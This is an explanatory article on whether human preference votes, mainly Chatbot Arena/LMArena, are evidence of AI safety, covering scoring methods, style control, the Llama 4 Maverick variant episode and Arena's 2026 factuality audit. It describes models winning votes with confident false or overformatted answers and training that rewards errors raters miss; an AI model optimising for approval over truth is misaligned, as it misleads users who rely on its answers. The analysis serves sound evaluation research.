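# Human preference ratings as evidence of AI model safety

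## What a preference rating measures, and when it could be evidence of safety

A preference rating is a person's statement of which of two AI answers they like better, or a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect very large numbers of these ratings. The ratings are cheap to collect, and they can be used where there is no answer key, which is the case for much of what people ask a chatbot. For example, anyone can say which of two poems or travel plans they prefer.

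Safety researchers study other properties of the same answers, such as whether the claims are true, whether the advice could hurt someone who follows it, and whether the model helps with a dangerous request or flatters a user into a bad decision. The target property is the one an evaluator sets out to measure. Truthfulness is the best-studied target property, probably because a researcher can check a claim against the world without first deciding what counts as harm. People care about truth and harm when they rate answers, so their ratings could carry information about both, though how much depends largely on what the rater notices.

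### One kind of vote, three uses

The most visible use of preference ratings is the preference leaderboard, a public ranking of models based on many people's pairwise votes. The largest, Arena, opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor presses one of four buttons: left is better, right is better, tie, or both are bad. The models' names appear after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that the site asks users only to compare answers because it is hard to hold so many different people to one grading rubric. Voters therefore apply their own ideas of "better", and none of the buttons concerns accuracy or harm.

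Developers also train models on ratings. A chatbot in training produces far more answers than people could read, so the developer first uses the ratings to train a second model, called a reward model, to score preferred answers above rejected ones. The developer then uses the reward model's scores in place of human ratings to adjust the chatbot towards answers that score well. If raters reward something by mistake, the reward model can learn to score it highly too.

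Third, preference ratings serve as a standard for other evaluations. Researchers who want a language model to judge answers in place of people usually validate it by measuring its agreement with people. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, name AlpacaEval, WildBench, MixEval and Arena-Hard as automatic benchmarks whose makers cite a high correlation with Arena votes. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, object that this validation is only as good as the human ratings it relies on, and that researchers often haven't made clear what those ratings measured.

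### From votes to a score

To turn a mass of separate votes into one list, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams. It gives each competitor a single score and assumes that the gap between two scores determines the odds of a win. If model A has score a and model B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. The computer searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, announced the switch to this method from Elo, the chess rating system. The post specified that a tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

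The published numbers still look like chess ratings. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains that a 400-point lead on this scale means odds of about 10 to 1. A 100-point lead therefore means odds of 10^(100/400), or about 1.78 to 1, so the higher-rated model wins about 64% of the votes and the other model wins more than a third.

The formula uses only the differences between models' scores. Adding 500 points to every score would leave every prediction unchanged, so a score of 1,400 has no meaning by itself, and no point on the scale marks the minimum for an acceptable model.

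The method assumes an unbiased sample of match-ups and a chain of comparisons that links every model to every other, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Chiang and colleagues cite statistical results under which the error bars remain valid even when real win rates do not follow the formula exactly. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds the formula's use in reward models less straightforward, because an Arena model is compared thousands of times, while a single answer in a training set may be compared only once.

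### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a score repeats, and validity is the degree to which it reflects the target property. Chehbouni and colleagues take this distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences. In their account, random error lowers reliability by scattering repeated measurements, while systematic error lowers validity by pushing them all in the same direction.

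Arena says that "the more you vote, the more reliable and representative the leaderboard becomes". The claim about reliability is right, because error bars shrink roughly with the square root of the number of votes, so four times as many votes halve them. In the sample output of *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open release of its ranking code, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has 1,124 points with a 95% interval of about 6 points either way, and an earlier preview of the same model has 1,098 points with an interval of about 16. Arena now also publishes a "rank spread", the best and worst rank that the intervals allow. The intervals and the rank spread measure only statistical uncertainty.

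More votes help against carelessness. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 Arena votes from 2025 and found over a thousand prompts that consisted of a bare greeting such as "hi there". Voters still picked a winner in 79% of those cases. If the picks were arbitrary, as the researchers suspect, they scatter in both directions and mostly cancel in a large sample. (In a small one they may not. When Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of the votes in a public Arena dataset with random ones, two of three test models moved by five places.)

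Collecting more votes does not remove a bias that most voters share. If people tend to believe whatever sounds confident, ten times as many votes give a more precise estimate of a score that still includes the bonus for sounding confident. Calling the sample "representative" is doubtful for a similar reason, since more votes from the same sort of visitor do not broaden it. Programming and software development, for instance, account for about 30% of all prompts, according to Jung and colleagues.

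Validity also depends on how scores are used. The American testing profession's 2014 standards, quoted in slides from the National Institute of Statistical Sciences (NISS, 2015), define it as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use, so each use needs its own evidence. Arena votes may be excellent evidence of which chatbot people will enjoy but poor evidence of which one tells the truth. Arena's founders, Chiang and colleagues, named "human satisfaction" as the ultimate metric in conference slides, and acknowledged in their 2024 paper that the study concentrates on helpfulness and "overlooks" safety.

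That paper includes one test relevant to truthfulness. Chiang and colleagues drew a random sample of battles in which GPT-4-Turbo faced one of two weaker models, and asked graduate students to vote blind after checking the answers' facts with a search engine. This took 3 to 5 minutes per pair. Ordinary voters agreed with these experts in 73% to 83% of cases, and the experts agreed with each other in 79% to 90%. The researchers read this as a sign of decent vote quality, which is fair for a general ranking. But they attribute the gap between the two ranges mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, and those votes matter most when the ratings are used to judge truthfulness.

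### A relative vote and an absolute threshold

A pairwise vote records which of two answers a voter judged better, but safety usually depends on whether an answer is good enough. If two models both recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine and one explains it more clearly, the clearer one wins the vote. That result is correct, because the site only asked which answer was better. Leaderboard scores are also relative, so if every model became more dangerous at the same pace, the scores would not change.

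Arena's fourth button, "both are bad", is the only one that records an absolute judgement. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) assume that each voter has a threshold r, the lowest quality they will accept. The voter rejects both answers if even the better one falls below r, and otherwise chooses the better one. To test whether the threshold changes over time, the researchers used about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed.

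Arena voters became pickier over time. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average share of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs met often in both years, and the share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The trend also appeared within individual voters, whom the researchers tracked by network address. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes, however, was flat in 2024. Chen and colleagues count both a higher threshold and closer scrutiny as pickiness, so some of the rise may come from people who had learned to spot flaws. Either way, what counts as "acceptable" on Arena appears to depend on what people have come to expect of AI, and a safety threshold should not shift with those expectations. The ranking also discards most of this information, because an analyst either drops the "both are bad"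 votes, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* does, or treats them as ties and gives each model half a win.

Another difficulty is that serious failures are rare, so they barely change an average rating. A model might match its rival except that it gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a hundred. Even if every voter notices and votes against those answers, its win rate falls only from 50% to 49.5%, which lowers its rating by about 3.5 points. That is less than the error bar on Gemini 2.5 Pro's rating above. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had the same problem in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* when they tried to measure how much different faults lower people's overall ratings. Harmful answers made up less than 1% of their sample, too few to show whether harm lowers ratings at all.

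### When the rater misses the error

Errors that nobody notices are a worse problem than errors that are rare. The following example uses invented numbers. One answer is false and confident, the other is true and hedged. A rater who misses the error prefers the false answer 65% of the time, because it reads better. A rater who sees the error prefers it only 10% of the time. Suppose 20% of raters see it. The false answer then wins

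0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 10% = 54%

of the votes. If every match-up between two models looked like this, the model with the false answers would lead by about 28 points. It stops winning once about 27% of raters see the error, since 65 − 55s falls to 50 when s, the share who see it, reaches 15/55.

No rater in this example prefers falsehood. Raters who notice the error vote heavily against it, but there are too few of them to decide the result. Collecting more votes reduces the uncertainty in the ranking but doesn't correct it. After 100 votes, the 95% interval for the gap runs from roughly −40 to +98 points, which is too wide to show which model ranks higher. After 10,000 votes, it runs from about 21 to 35 points, so we can be confident that the model with the false answers ranks higher.

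If 90% of raters see the error and nothing else changes, the result reverses. The false answer wins 15.5% of votes, and the same voting procedure becomes decent evidence of truthfulness. The main condition under which a preference rating could count as safety evidence is therefore that raters can see the failure and care about it more than about the answer's style. There is reason to doubt that raters on an open website can see it, because people often ask questions they don't know the answer to.

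Hosking and colleagues provide some evidence for both halves of the invented example. They had one group of crowdworkers rate answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality and a different group mark specific errors in the same answers. Factual errors lowered the overall score, but by much less than a refusal to answer did. The researchers also instructed models to write either assertively or cautiously, hid the instructions from the raters, and checked 300 examples for each error type themselves. Crowdworkers found too few factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers' own check found fewer. The models date from 2023 and the "experts" were the paper's three authors, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems.

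### Failing to track and making worse

Whether preference ratings track a property such as truthfulness is a separate question from whether optimising for those ratings makes the property worse. Ratings unrelated to truthfulness would be useless as evidence of it, but training on them would not necessarily make a model less truthful. Ratings may also track truthfulness reasonably well across the answers models give today, then stop doing so once training selects for the highest-rated answers.

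Economists call this second pattern Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) treat it as what flawed benchmarks and flawed training rewards have in common, though they caution that a symptom alone does not establish the mechanism. The invented example shows how the law could apply to preference ratings. Training on raters' votes pushes a model towards the false, confident answer if fewer than 27% of them see the error, and away from it if more than 27% do. But the percentage who see errors may change during training, because a model that earns reward for errors people miss, and loses it for errors they catch, may end up making a larger share of the kind they miss.

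The two questions also call for different evidence. Learning whether ratings track truthfulness requires checking the rated answers independently and comparing the results with the ratings. Learning whether optimising for ratings does damage requires comparing models before and after training on ratings, or models that differ only in that training. Hosking and colleagues made the first kind of comparison with some care and describe their evidence on the second question as preliminary. A developer can also optimise for ratings without training on them, by trying several variants of a model on a leaderboard and releasing the one with the highest score. This selects for whatever voters reward. Arena confirms that companies test unreleased variants on its site under codenames.

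## Llama 4 Maverick and the style of winning answers on Chatbot Arena

On 5 April 2025 Meta released two language models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, which anyone could download and run. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), praised Maverick's performance for its cost and cited an Arena score of 1,417. That score put Maverick second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o, but it belonged to "an experimental chat version" that Meta had not released. Meta wrote in its documentation that it had "optimized" this version "for conversationality", according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). When Arena voters rated the downloadable version, it came 32nd, the software engineer Goedecke reports in *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?* The ranks alone do not show how often voters would choose one version over the other,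 because the number of places between them depends on how many other models scored in between.

Arena objected within days in a statement that the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. It said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena promised to update its policy and published more than 2,000 battles. A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments "with all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena". The Verge noted that Meta had not explicitly broken Arena's rules.

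Meta also faced a more serious rumour, that it had trained Llama 4 on the test questions of other benchmarks. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president for generative AI, denied it and attributed the uneven quality that users saw to implementations that still needed stabilising. According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, Yann LeCun, who was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His account is consistent with what happened on Arena but doesn't support the rumour about test questions.

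Meta did not offer the 1,417 rating as evidence of safety, and its announcement describes separate adversarial testing. Its use of a different chat variant on the Arena still matters here, because a rating applies only to the version people rated. Even if the votes had been good evidence of the chat variant's truthfulness, a developer who downloaded the public Maverick could not have relied on them.

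The published battles give some idea of what voters liked. The news site The Decoder (2025) found that the variant consistently wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. In an example from Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation of AI models, a user asked what time it was, and the variant replied with several bulleted options, bold text and emojis without answering the question.

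Goedecke suspects that style decides so many votes because the content has become hard to judge. He asked Arena about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British-ruled India and received two long answers that broadly agreed but emphasised different points, and he could not tell which was better. A voter who cannot tell either may well choose the answer with the tidier layout. Goedecke adds that someone debugging code finds out fairly soon which model's help works, so a model can do well on Arena without becoming popular for real work.

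### How Arena controls for style

Arena was working on this problem before Llama 4. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which adds a few terms to the Bradley-Terry model to estimate how much of an AI model's score comes from the look of its answers.

A program first measures both answers in every battle on four features: length in tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), number of headings, number of lists and number of bold passages. For each feature it takes the difference between the two answers and divides by their sum:

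z = (A's value − B's value) / (A's value + B's value)

The division makes the difference proportional. If the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, z is about 0.02, and if they have 40 and 20 tokens it is about 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. The program then rescales the four values to comparable units and adds them to the formula for a win:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + g1·z1 + g2·z2 + g3·z3 + g4·z4))

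Here a and b are the model scores, as before, and each g is the weight for one style feature. The computer fits the scores and weights together. If longer answers tend to win no matter which model wrote them, the weight on length accounts for that advantage, so the model scores no longer include it.

Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Assuming these are weights per standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival gains about 43 points on Arena's scale, which means it wins 56% of the votes between two otherwise equal models. The same increase in bold text adds about 3 points.

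Some ranks changed a lot. Grok-2-mini, a small model from Elon Musk's xAI, fell from 6th to 18th, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. A version of ChatGPT-4o stayed in first place.

LMSYS acknowledges that the analysis is observational, so longer answers may win partly because they are better. An answer that works through a problem step by step is longer and also more likely to be right, and style control would then remove credit the model deserved. In LMSYS's own figures, leaving length out of the regression raises the weight on lists from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because answers with more lists tend to be longer. The weight on length could likewise reflect some of the effect of thoroughness or of sounding sure, which the regression doesn't include.

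A later version, described in Arena's *Sentiment Control*, also controls for the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, which a Google model sorts into five classes from very negative to very positive. With these controls, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 drop in rank, while Anthropic's more subdued Claude 3.7 rises. This is the best evidence that style helped the experimental Maverick rank high, though Arena describes this analysis too as observational.

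Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Arena's instructions to the classifier define a neutral tone as "calm, factual, straightforward, objective", and neutral answers lost to every other tone except the mildly negative. They even lost narrowly to very negative answers, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. The classifier does not measure accuracy, so these figures do not show that voters preferred falsehoods. They do suggest that a model does worse on Arena when it sounds sober, although many people would want that tone from a chatbot giving medical or legal information.

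Neither version of the method includes a term for expressed confidence. A short, plain answer in a neutral tone can still state something false with complete confidence. Arena could add a measure of confidence, since the formula accepts any feature that someone can count or classify, but a developer could also look for a feature that Arena does not yet control for.

Errors that voters miss are a harder problem, because the regression relies only on the votes. Suppose the two answers in the previous section's invented example, one false and confident, the other true and hedged, have the same length, formatting and tone. Every z is then zero, so the extra terms vanish and the model with the false answers keeps its whole lead. A term for confidence might reduce that lead, but it would not identify which answer was false.

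### Twenty-seven private variants

Style control adjusts a ranking after people have voted, but it does not limit how many variants a developer tests beforehand. *The Leaderboard Illusion* sampled Arena battles between January and March 2025 and counted 27 unreleased Meta variants on the main leaderboard in March alone, just before the Llama 4 launch. Google had ten over the whole period. Meta was testing another 16 on Arena's separate image leaderboard, for a total of 43. Arena did not require developers to make every tested model public, so a developer could pick the variant with the best score and withhold the other results, which the paper calls selective disclosure.

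Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models to voters too rarely. They disclose this in the paper. Their count of variants is probably too low, if anything, because it covers only three months and mostly one leaderboard. They also point to a week in November 2024 when a Google model took first place, an OpenAI model replaced it six days later, and a newer Google model took the lead the next day. They doubt that Google could have done this without testing several variants at once, which is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial.

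To see what a developer gains, the researchers submitted the same small Cohere model to Arena twice, without telling Arena the entries were identical. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four models in between. They also submitted two variants of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the intervals around the two identical entries overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This is correct, since the 17-point gap is only about 1.1 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance error in an estimate). But it doesn't answer the researchers' argument that a developer who can choose the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. The 38-point gap between the two different variants is about 2.2 standard errors, so it more likely reflects a real difference in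 how much voters liked them.

LMArena also argues that the gain from testing many variants soon disappears, because the site keeps collecting votes after the testing phase and the new votes do not repeat the luck of the earlier ones. By its own analysis, the gain is around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and then shrinks towards zero. It rejects the much larger gains in the paper's simulation because, it says, the researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. This objection has some merit, since the paper itself gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants in one place and about 100 points from 10 variants in another. LMArena has also promised that if a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, it will mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes have come in.

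A simple calculation supports Arena's position on luck. Suppose that 27 variants are equally good and that each score has a standard error of 10 points, which corresponds to roughly 1,200 votes. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest score will be, on average, about two standard errors, or 20 points, too high. That is enough to turn an even contest into a predicted win rate of 53%. If Arena then collects an equal number of new votes for the winning variant and pools them with the old ones, the overestimate falls to 10 points. With nine times as many new votes as old ones, it falls to 2.

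Now suppose that the 27 variants know the same facts and make the same mistakes, but differ in style. Some use more emojis, others write longer answers, and the scores they would reach with unlimited votes have a standard deviation of 20 points. With the 10 points of noise, the total standard deviation is √(20² + 10²), or about 22 points, and the best-scoring variant comes out about 45 points above the average. Style accounts for 400/500 of the variance, so on average about 36 of the 45 points come from style and 9 from luck. Fresh votes remove the 9 points but not the 36, because new visitors like the same things as the old ones.

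In this example, a developer gains 36 points by choosing among 27 equally truthful variants, so the scores don't help someone who wants to know which variant is most truthful. LMArena writes that any non-trivial boost "has to come from substantial model improvements", and that helping developers find their best model is a good thing. This is true almost by definition if "best" means most liked.

Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, is disappointed that Arena's first replies did not address this kind of cherry-picking. He would like a footnote next to each top model listing how many variants its developer tested and all their scores. These scores would also help researchers study preference ratings. If 27 variants come from the same base model, the spread of their scores indicates how much tuning alone can change the votes, and researchers could check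 whether the variants that won most often also made more errors. Arena's stated safeguard was to publish a score only for the model a developer releases. The safeguard failed in Maverick's case because the score in Meta's announcement belonged to a variant that the public could not download.

### The incentive to tune for votes

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues observe in *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) that these rankings influence which model people use, how much publicity and funding a company gets, and ultimately its revenue. Their paper is mainly about fraud, but the same incentives apply to developers who follow the rules. A company that tunes a chatbot to be chattier and enters it openly isn't cheating and can expect to rise in the ranking. Fleisig and colleagues cite other work that treats leaderboards as a game in which each developer decides how much to invest in training for a particular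 benchmark. If one developer invests more, its rivals have to do the same or accept a lower place.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports an experiment on how much such an investment can achieve. The researchers trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The training differed only in the share of data from Arena battles, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o compare each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. They also tested each copy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

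| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the exam score barely moved. LMArena points out that a language model, rather than human voters, judged the Arena-Hard answers, so the experiment does not show a gain of that size on Arena. That objection is fair, and the gain may also include real progress on the kinds of tasks Arena users set. Still, a developer could evidently make a model much more appealing to a judge meant to imitate Arena voters without making it more knowledgeable. The exam also gives little sign that the model became less knowledgeable, but it does not show whether the model invents more, because a multiple-choice exam does not test for false details in long answers.

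### Whether the winning answers were wrong

Surge AI makes a stronger accusation, that Arena's voters reward hallucination, meaning false claims that a model presents as fact. The company reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one vote about cake pans, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The rectangular pan's base is nearly twice as large, at 117 square inches to about 64, which the voter could have checked with simple arithmetic. In another vote, the winning answer said that Dorothy speaks a line from *The Wizard of Oz* when she first sees the Emerald City, but she says it on arriving in Oz.

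Surge AI attributes the cake-pan vote to how confident the wrong answer looked. That may be right, but a vote does not record the voter's reasons, and Surge chose the two examples to make its point. It also claims, without citing a measurement, that voters spend two seconds skimming. Surge sells evaluation by paid reviewers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that unpaid volunteers do this poorly.

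The 52% disagreement rate is difficult to interpret. Surge does not explain how it selected the 500 votes or whether its reviewers knew which answer had won. A reviewer who knows the winner and expects careless voters will probably disagree more often. The rate is also surprisingly high. Voters who chose between the two answers by tossing a coin would disagree with any reviewer half the time, so at face value Surge's result means that Arena votes contain no information about quality.

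In Chiang and colleagues' study, by contrast, graduate students who fact-checked the answers disagreed with ordinary voters in at most 27% of cases. Those voters had an easier task, because the study paired a strong model with weaker ones. Arena's founders, who ran the study, also had an interest in a good result. Surge may have looked at closer contests, or counted a disagreement when a reviewer would have called a tie. The two examples prove that a false answer can win, but until someone repeats Surge's review with a random sample and blind reviewers, the 52% is weak evidence about Arena votes in general.

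There is even less evidence about Maverick in particular. Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* describes reading through the published battles and being baffled that users preferred the variant's "often incorrect and overly verbose responses". This is a reader's impression. The article does not count errors for the variant or the models it beat, and it does not compare the variant with the Maverick that Meta released.

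Such a comparison would mean giving both versions the same prompts and checking every factual claim in their answers. The checkers would also have to decide whether to measure hallucination per claim or per answer, since a longer answer has more room for mistakes. If 2% of claims are false in both versions, a 10-claim answer has an 18% chance of containing at least one false claim, and a 30-claim answer has a 45% chance. The wordier version would then mislead users more often, even though its claims were just as accurate.

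The case is therefore good evidence that a developer can gain a high rank on Arena by selecting for style. It does not show that the chat-tuned Maverick hallucinated more than the released one. The battles that Arena published include the prompts, answers and votes, so anyone could partly check this from April 2025 onwards. In 2026, Arena itself fact-checked answers that people had voted for.

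## Arena's 2026 fact-check of the answers people voted for

On 14 July 2026 Arena launched a ranking that combines people's votes with a fact-check of the answers they voted on. Arena explained that votes may not always reflect whether an answer is correct, because checking claims by hand is slow and laborious. The ranking covers Text Arena (the main chat leaderboard) and Search Arena (where models can look things up on the web). Visitors have to switch it on in the leaderboard's filters, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026).

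Surge AI had reviewed 500 votes without explaining how it chose them. Arena drew a random sample of about 170,000 battles, which makes its audit much better evidence about Arena answers in general. But AI systems did the checking, so the reliability of the results depends on how accurately those systems check facts.

### Extracting and checking the claims

Arena first splits each answer into atomic claims, statements small enough to be true or false on their own. It keeps only claims that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web, such as "The current president of the US is 82 years old" or a statement about a default setting in PyTorch, a programming library. It leaves out opinions, such as "The current president is doing a good job", and statements inside fiction, such as the age of a boy in a story the model made up.

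Several search agents, which are AI systems that look for evidence online, then check each claim separately. Together they produce a probability that the claim is true. Arena calibrates these probabilities by adjusting them using a set of claims whose truth is already established. Ideally, about 80% of the claims given a calibrated probability of 80% are true.

A checker can be well calibrated without being able to tell true claims from false ones. Arena found that 87% of the claims in Text Arena were true, so a checker that gave every claim a probability of 87% would be perfectly calibrated. We would also need to know how often Arena's agents give a false claim a high probability, and Arena's description of its method doesn't include that rate.

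Two of Arena's own examples show how a checker can go wrong. Arena gives "The Eiffel Tower is 330 meters tall" as an example of incorrect information, but the tower has been 330 metres tall since 2022, when a new antenna added six metres. The claim about an 82-year-old president was true in December 2024, when Joe Biden was in office, but false when Arena published it in 2026. An agent that checks an old conversation against today's web could therefore mark a correct answer as false, unless it accounts for the conversation's date. Arena does not describe how its agents handle dates.

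### Turning the claims into a win or a loss

For each answer, Arena averages the probabilities of all its claims. The answer with the higher average wins the factuality contest, and a larger gap makes it a stronger win. An S-shaped curve, the same kind that the Bradley-Terry model uses, converts the gap into a number between 0 and 1:

factuality outcome for A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(tA − tB) / T))

Here tA and tB are the average truth probabilities of the two answers, and T is a constant called the temperature. A lower temperature makes a small gap between tA and tB count more.

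Suppose answer A makes ten claims. The agents give eight of them a 95% probability of being true and the other two a 20% probability, so A's average is 80%. Answer B makes four claims, all at 95%. A's average minus B's is −0.15. With an assumed temperature of 0.1, A's outcome is 1 / (1 + e^1.5), or 0.18, and B's is 0.82. With a temperature of 0.05, A's outcome would be 0.05.

Arena chooses the temperature so that the factuality outcomes have the same variance as people's votes, which probably makes it quite low. A vote counts as 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie, so if a third of votes are ties and the rest split evenly, their variance is about 0.167. That is twice the variance of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The factuality outcomes can vary that much only if most of them are close to 0 or 1, so a modest difference in accuracy often counts as an almost complete win.

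Arena then fits one score per model to the votes and the factuality outcomes together, using what it calls a composite Bradley-Terry model. The fit minimises a weighted sum of two errors, one in predicting the votes and one in predicting the factuality outcomes, plus a small penalty that keeps the scores from becoming extreme. By default, the votes have a weight of 75% and factuality has a weight of 25%.

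To continue the example, suppose that every match-up between two models looks like this one, and that voters prefer the longer answer A 60% of the time. If both errors are averages per battle, the fit treats A's model as winning

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 18% = 49.5%

of the time. On votes alone it would lead by about 70 points, and in the combined ranking it trails by about 3.

The audit can also correct an error that style control could not. In the first section's invented example, the false and confident answer won 54% of votes because most raters missed the mistake. If the agents catch it, the answer's factuality outcome is close to zero and its combined win rate falls to about 40.5%, which turns a 28-point rating lead into a deficit of about 67 points.

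Arena claims that when factuality has a weight of 25%, models that are not factual are "essentially unable to top the leaderboard". That depends on how close the vote is. One percentage point of votes counts as much as three percentage points of factuality, so a model that wins 60% of votes against a rival stays ahead even if its factuality outcomes average 0.25. Margins are usually smaller near the top of the ranking. A model that wins 52% of votes needs an average factuality outcome of at least 0.44 to stay ahead, so a clearly less accurate model would lose its place.

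### Answers that make no checkable claims

A model can avoid false claims by making no claims, so Arena needed a rule for answers that abstain. It distinguishes four cases:

| Checkable claims in the battle | Factuality outcome |
|---|---|
| Both answers make some | The gap in average truth decides |
| Only one answer makes some, and they are true on the whole | Tie |
| Only one answer makes some, and they are false on the whole | That answer loses |
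| Neither answer makes any | No outcome, though the vote still counts |

An answer that abstains never loses under these rules. Arena argues that the factuality score should capture only the harm of confident misstatements, and it relies on the votes to penalize unhelpful answers. This seems reasonable for the combined ranking, since Hosking and colleagues found that raters penalize refusals heavily.

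The rule works less well for anyone using the factuality score by itself. Answer A in the example above, with an average of 80%, ties with a model that abstains but scores only 0.18 against the more careful answer B. A model that always abstained would tell users nothing, yet it would get at least a tie in every battle and so rank as average or better on factuality.

The rule for mostly true answers is also lenient. If "true on the whole" means an average above one half, an answer with six true claims and four false ones ties with "I don't know". One of the false claims could be a dangerous dose of a medicine, in which case abstaining would have been safer.

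### What the audit found

Arena checked more than 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 Text Arena battles and more than 700,000 from about 40,000 Search Arena battles. At least one answer contained a checkable claim in 76% of the Text battles and 88% of the Search battles. The fact-checking agents judged 87% of the Text claims and 89% of the Search claims to be true. Comparing these two rates does not measure how much web search helps, because Arena automatically sends prompts that seem to need the web to Search Arena, so the two sets contain different kinds of questions.

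Arena found a weak positive correlation between models' vote scores and their factuality scores. More popular models tend to be slightly more accurate, but popularity predicts accuracy poorly. Arena describes the two signals as "largely orthogonal", meaning mostly unrelated.

Most of the models that people like best lose points as the weight on factuality rises. A weak correlation between votes and factuality would produce this pattern even if those models were more accurate than average, so the pattern doesn't show that they are inaccurate. If the correlation were 0.3, for example, a model two standard deviations above average on votes would be, on average, only 0.6 standard deviations above average on factuality. It would lose points as the weight shifted towards factuality, despite being more accurate than most of its rivals.

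The fact-check raises the scores of some popular models and lowers others. OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI gain or stay level as the weight on factuality rises. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models lose or stay level, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 drop heavily. Arena concludes that people generally prefer Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's newest models are generally more factual. Most open-source models also lose points, though some from the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Tencent do not.

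Some newer models were less accurate than the ones they replaced. Grok 4 was solidly factual, the Grok 4.1 series was much less so, and later versions recovered. In July 2026, the older Gemini 2.5 series was still Google's most factual. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, was more factual than any other Claude Opus model until version 4.8. Scores from votes rose over time at nearly every company, but only OpenAI's factuality improved steadily. The evidence for a decline at Google is unclear, because Arena writes in one place that Gemini seems to be getting less factual and in another that Google's and Anthropic's models stayed at a similar level over the past year.

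People came to like Google's and Anthropic's models more while the models' accuracy hardly improved. The models got better at something, perhaps writing, reasoning or following instructions, but a reader of the leaderboard could easily have mistaken their rising scores for progress on facts.

The comparison between companies would be more convincing if Arena named the models behind its search agents. In September 2026 Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do. Checking a claim against a web page is probably less prone to this bias than choosing the better of two answers. Still, an agent might accept a mistake because the model it runs on tends to make the same one, which would favour one company's models in every battle.

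Arena also found that accuracy differed only slightly between subject areas. Claims about mathematics were the most accurate, claims about software, medicine and science were reasonably accurate, and claims about law and government were the least accurate.

### Average truth and the number of false claims

The audit measures the average truth of an answer's claims, not the number of false claims a user reads. Search answers were slightly more accurate per claim than text answers, but they contained more false claims because they made more claims overall. Text answers contained about five checkable claims on average. If 13% of them were false, that is roughly 0.65 false claims per answer. Search answers contained nearly ten, of which 11% were false, or about one per answer.

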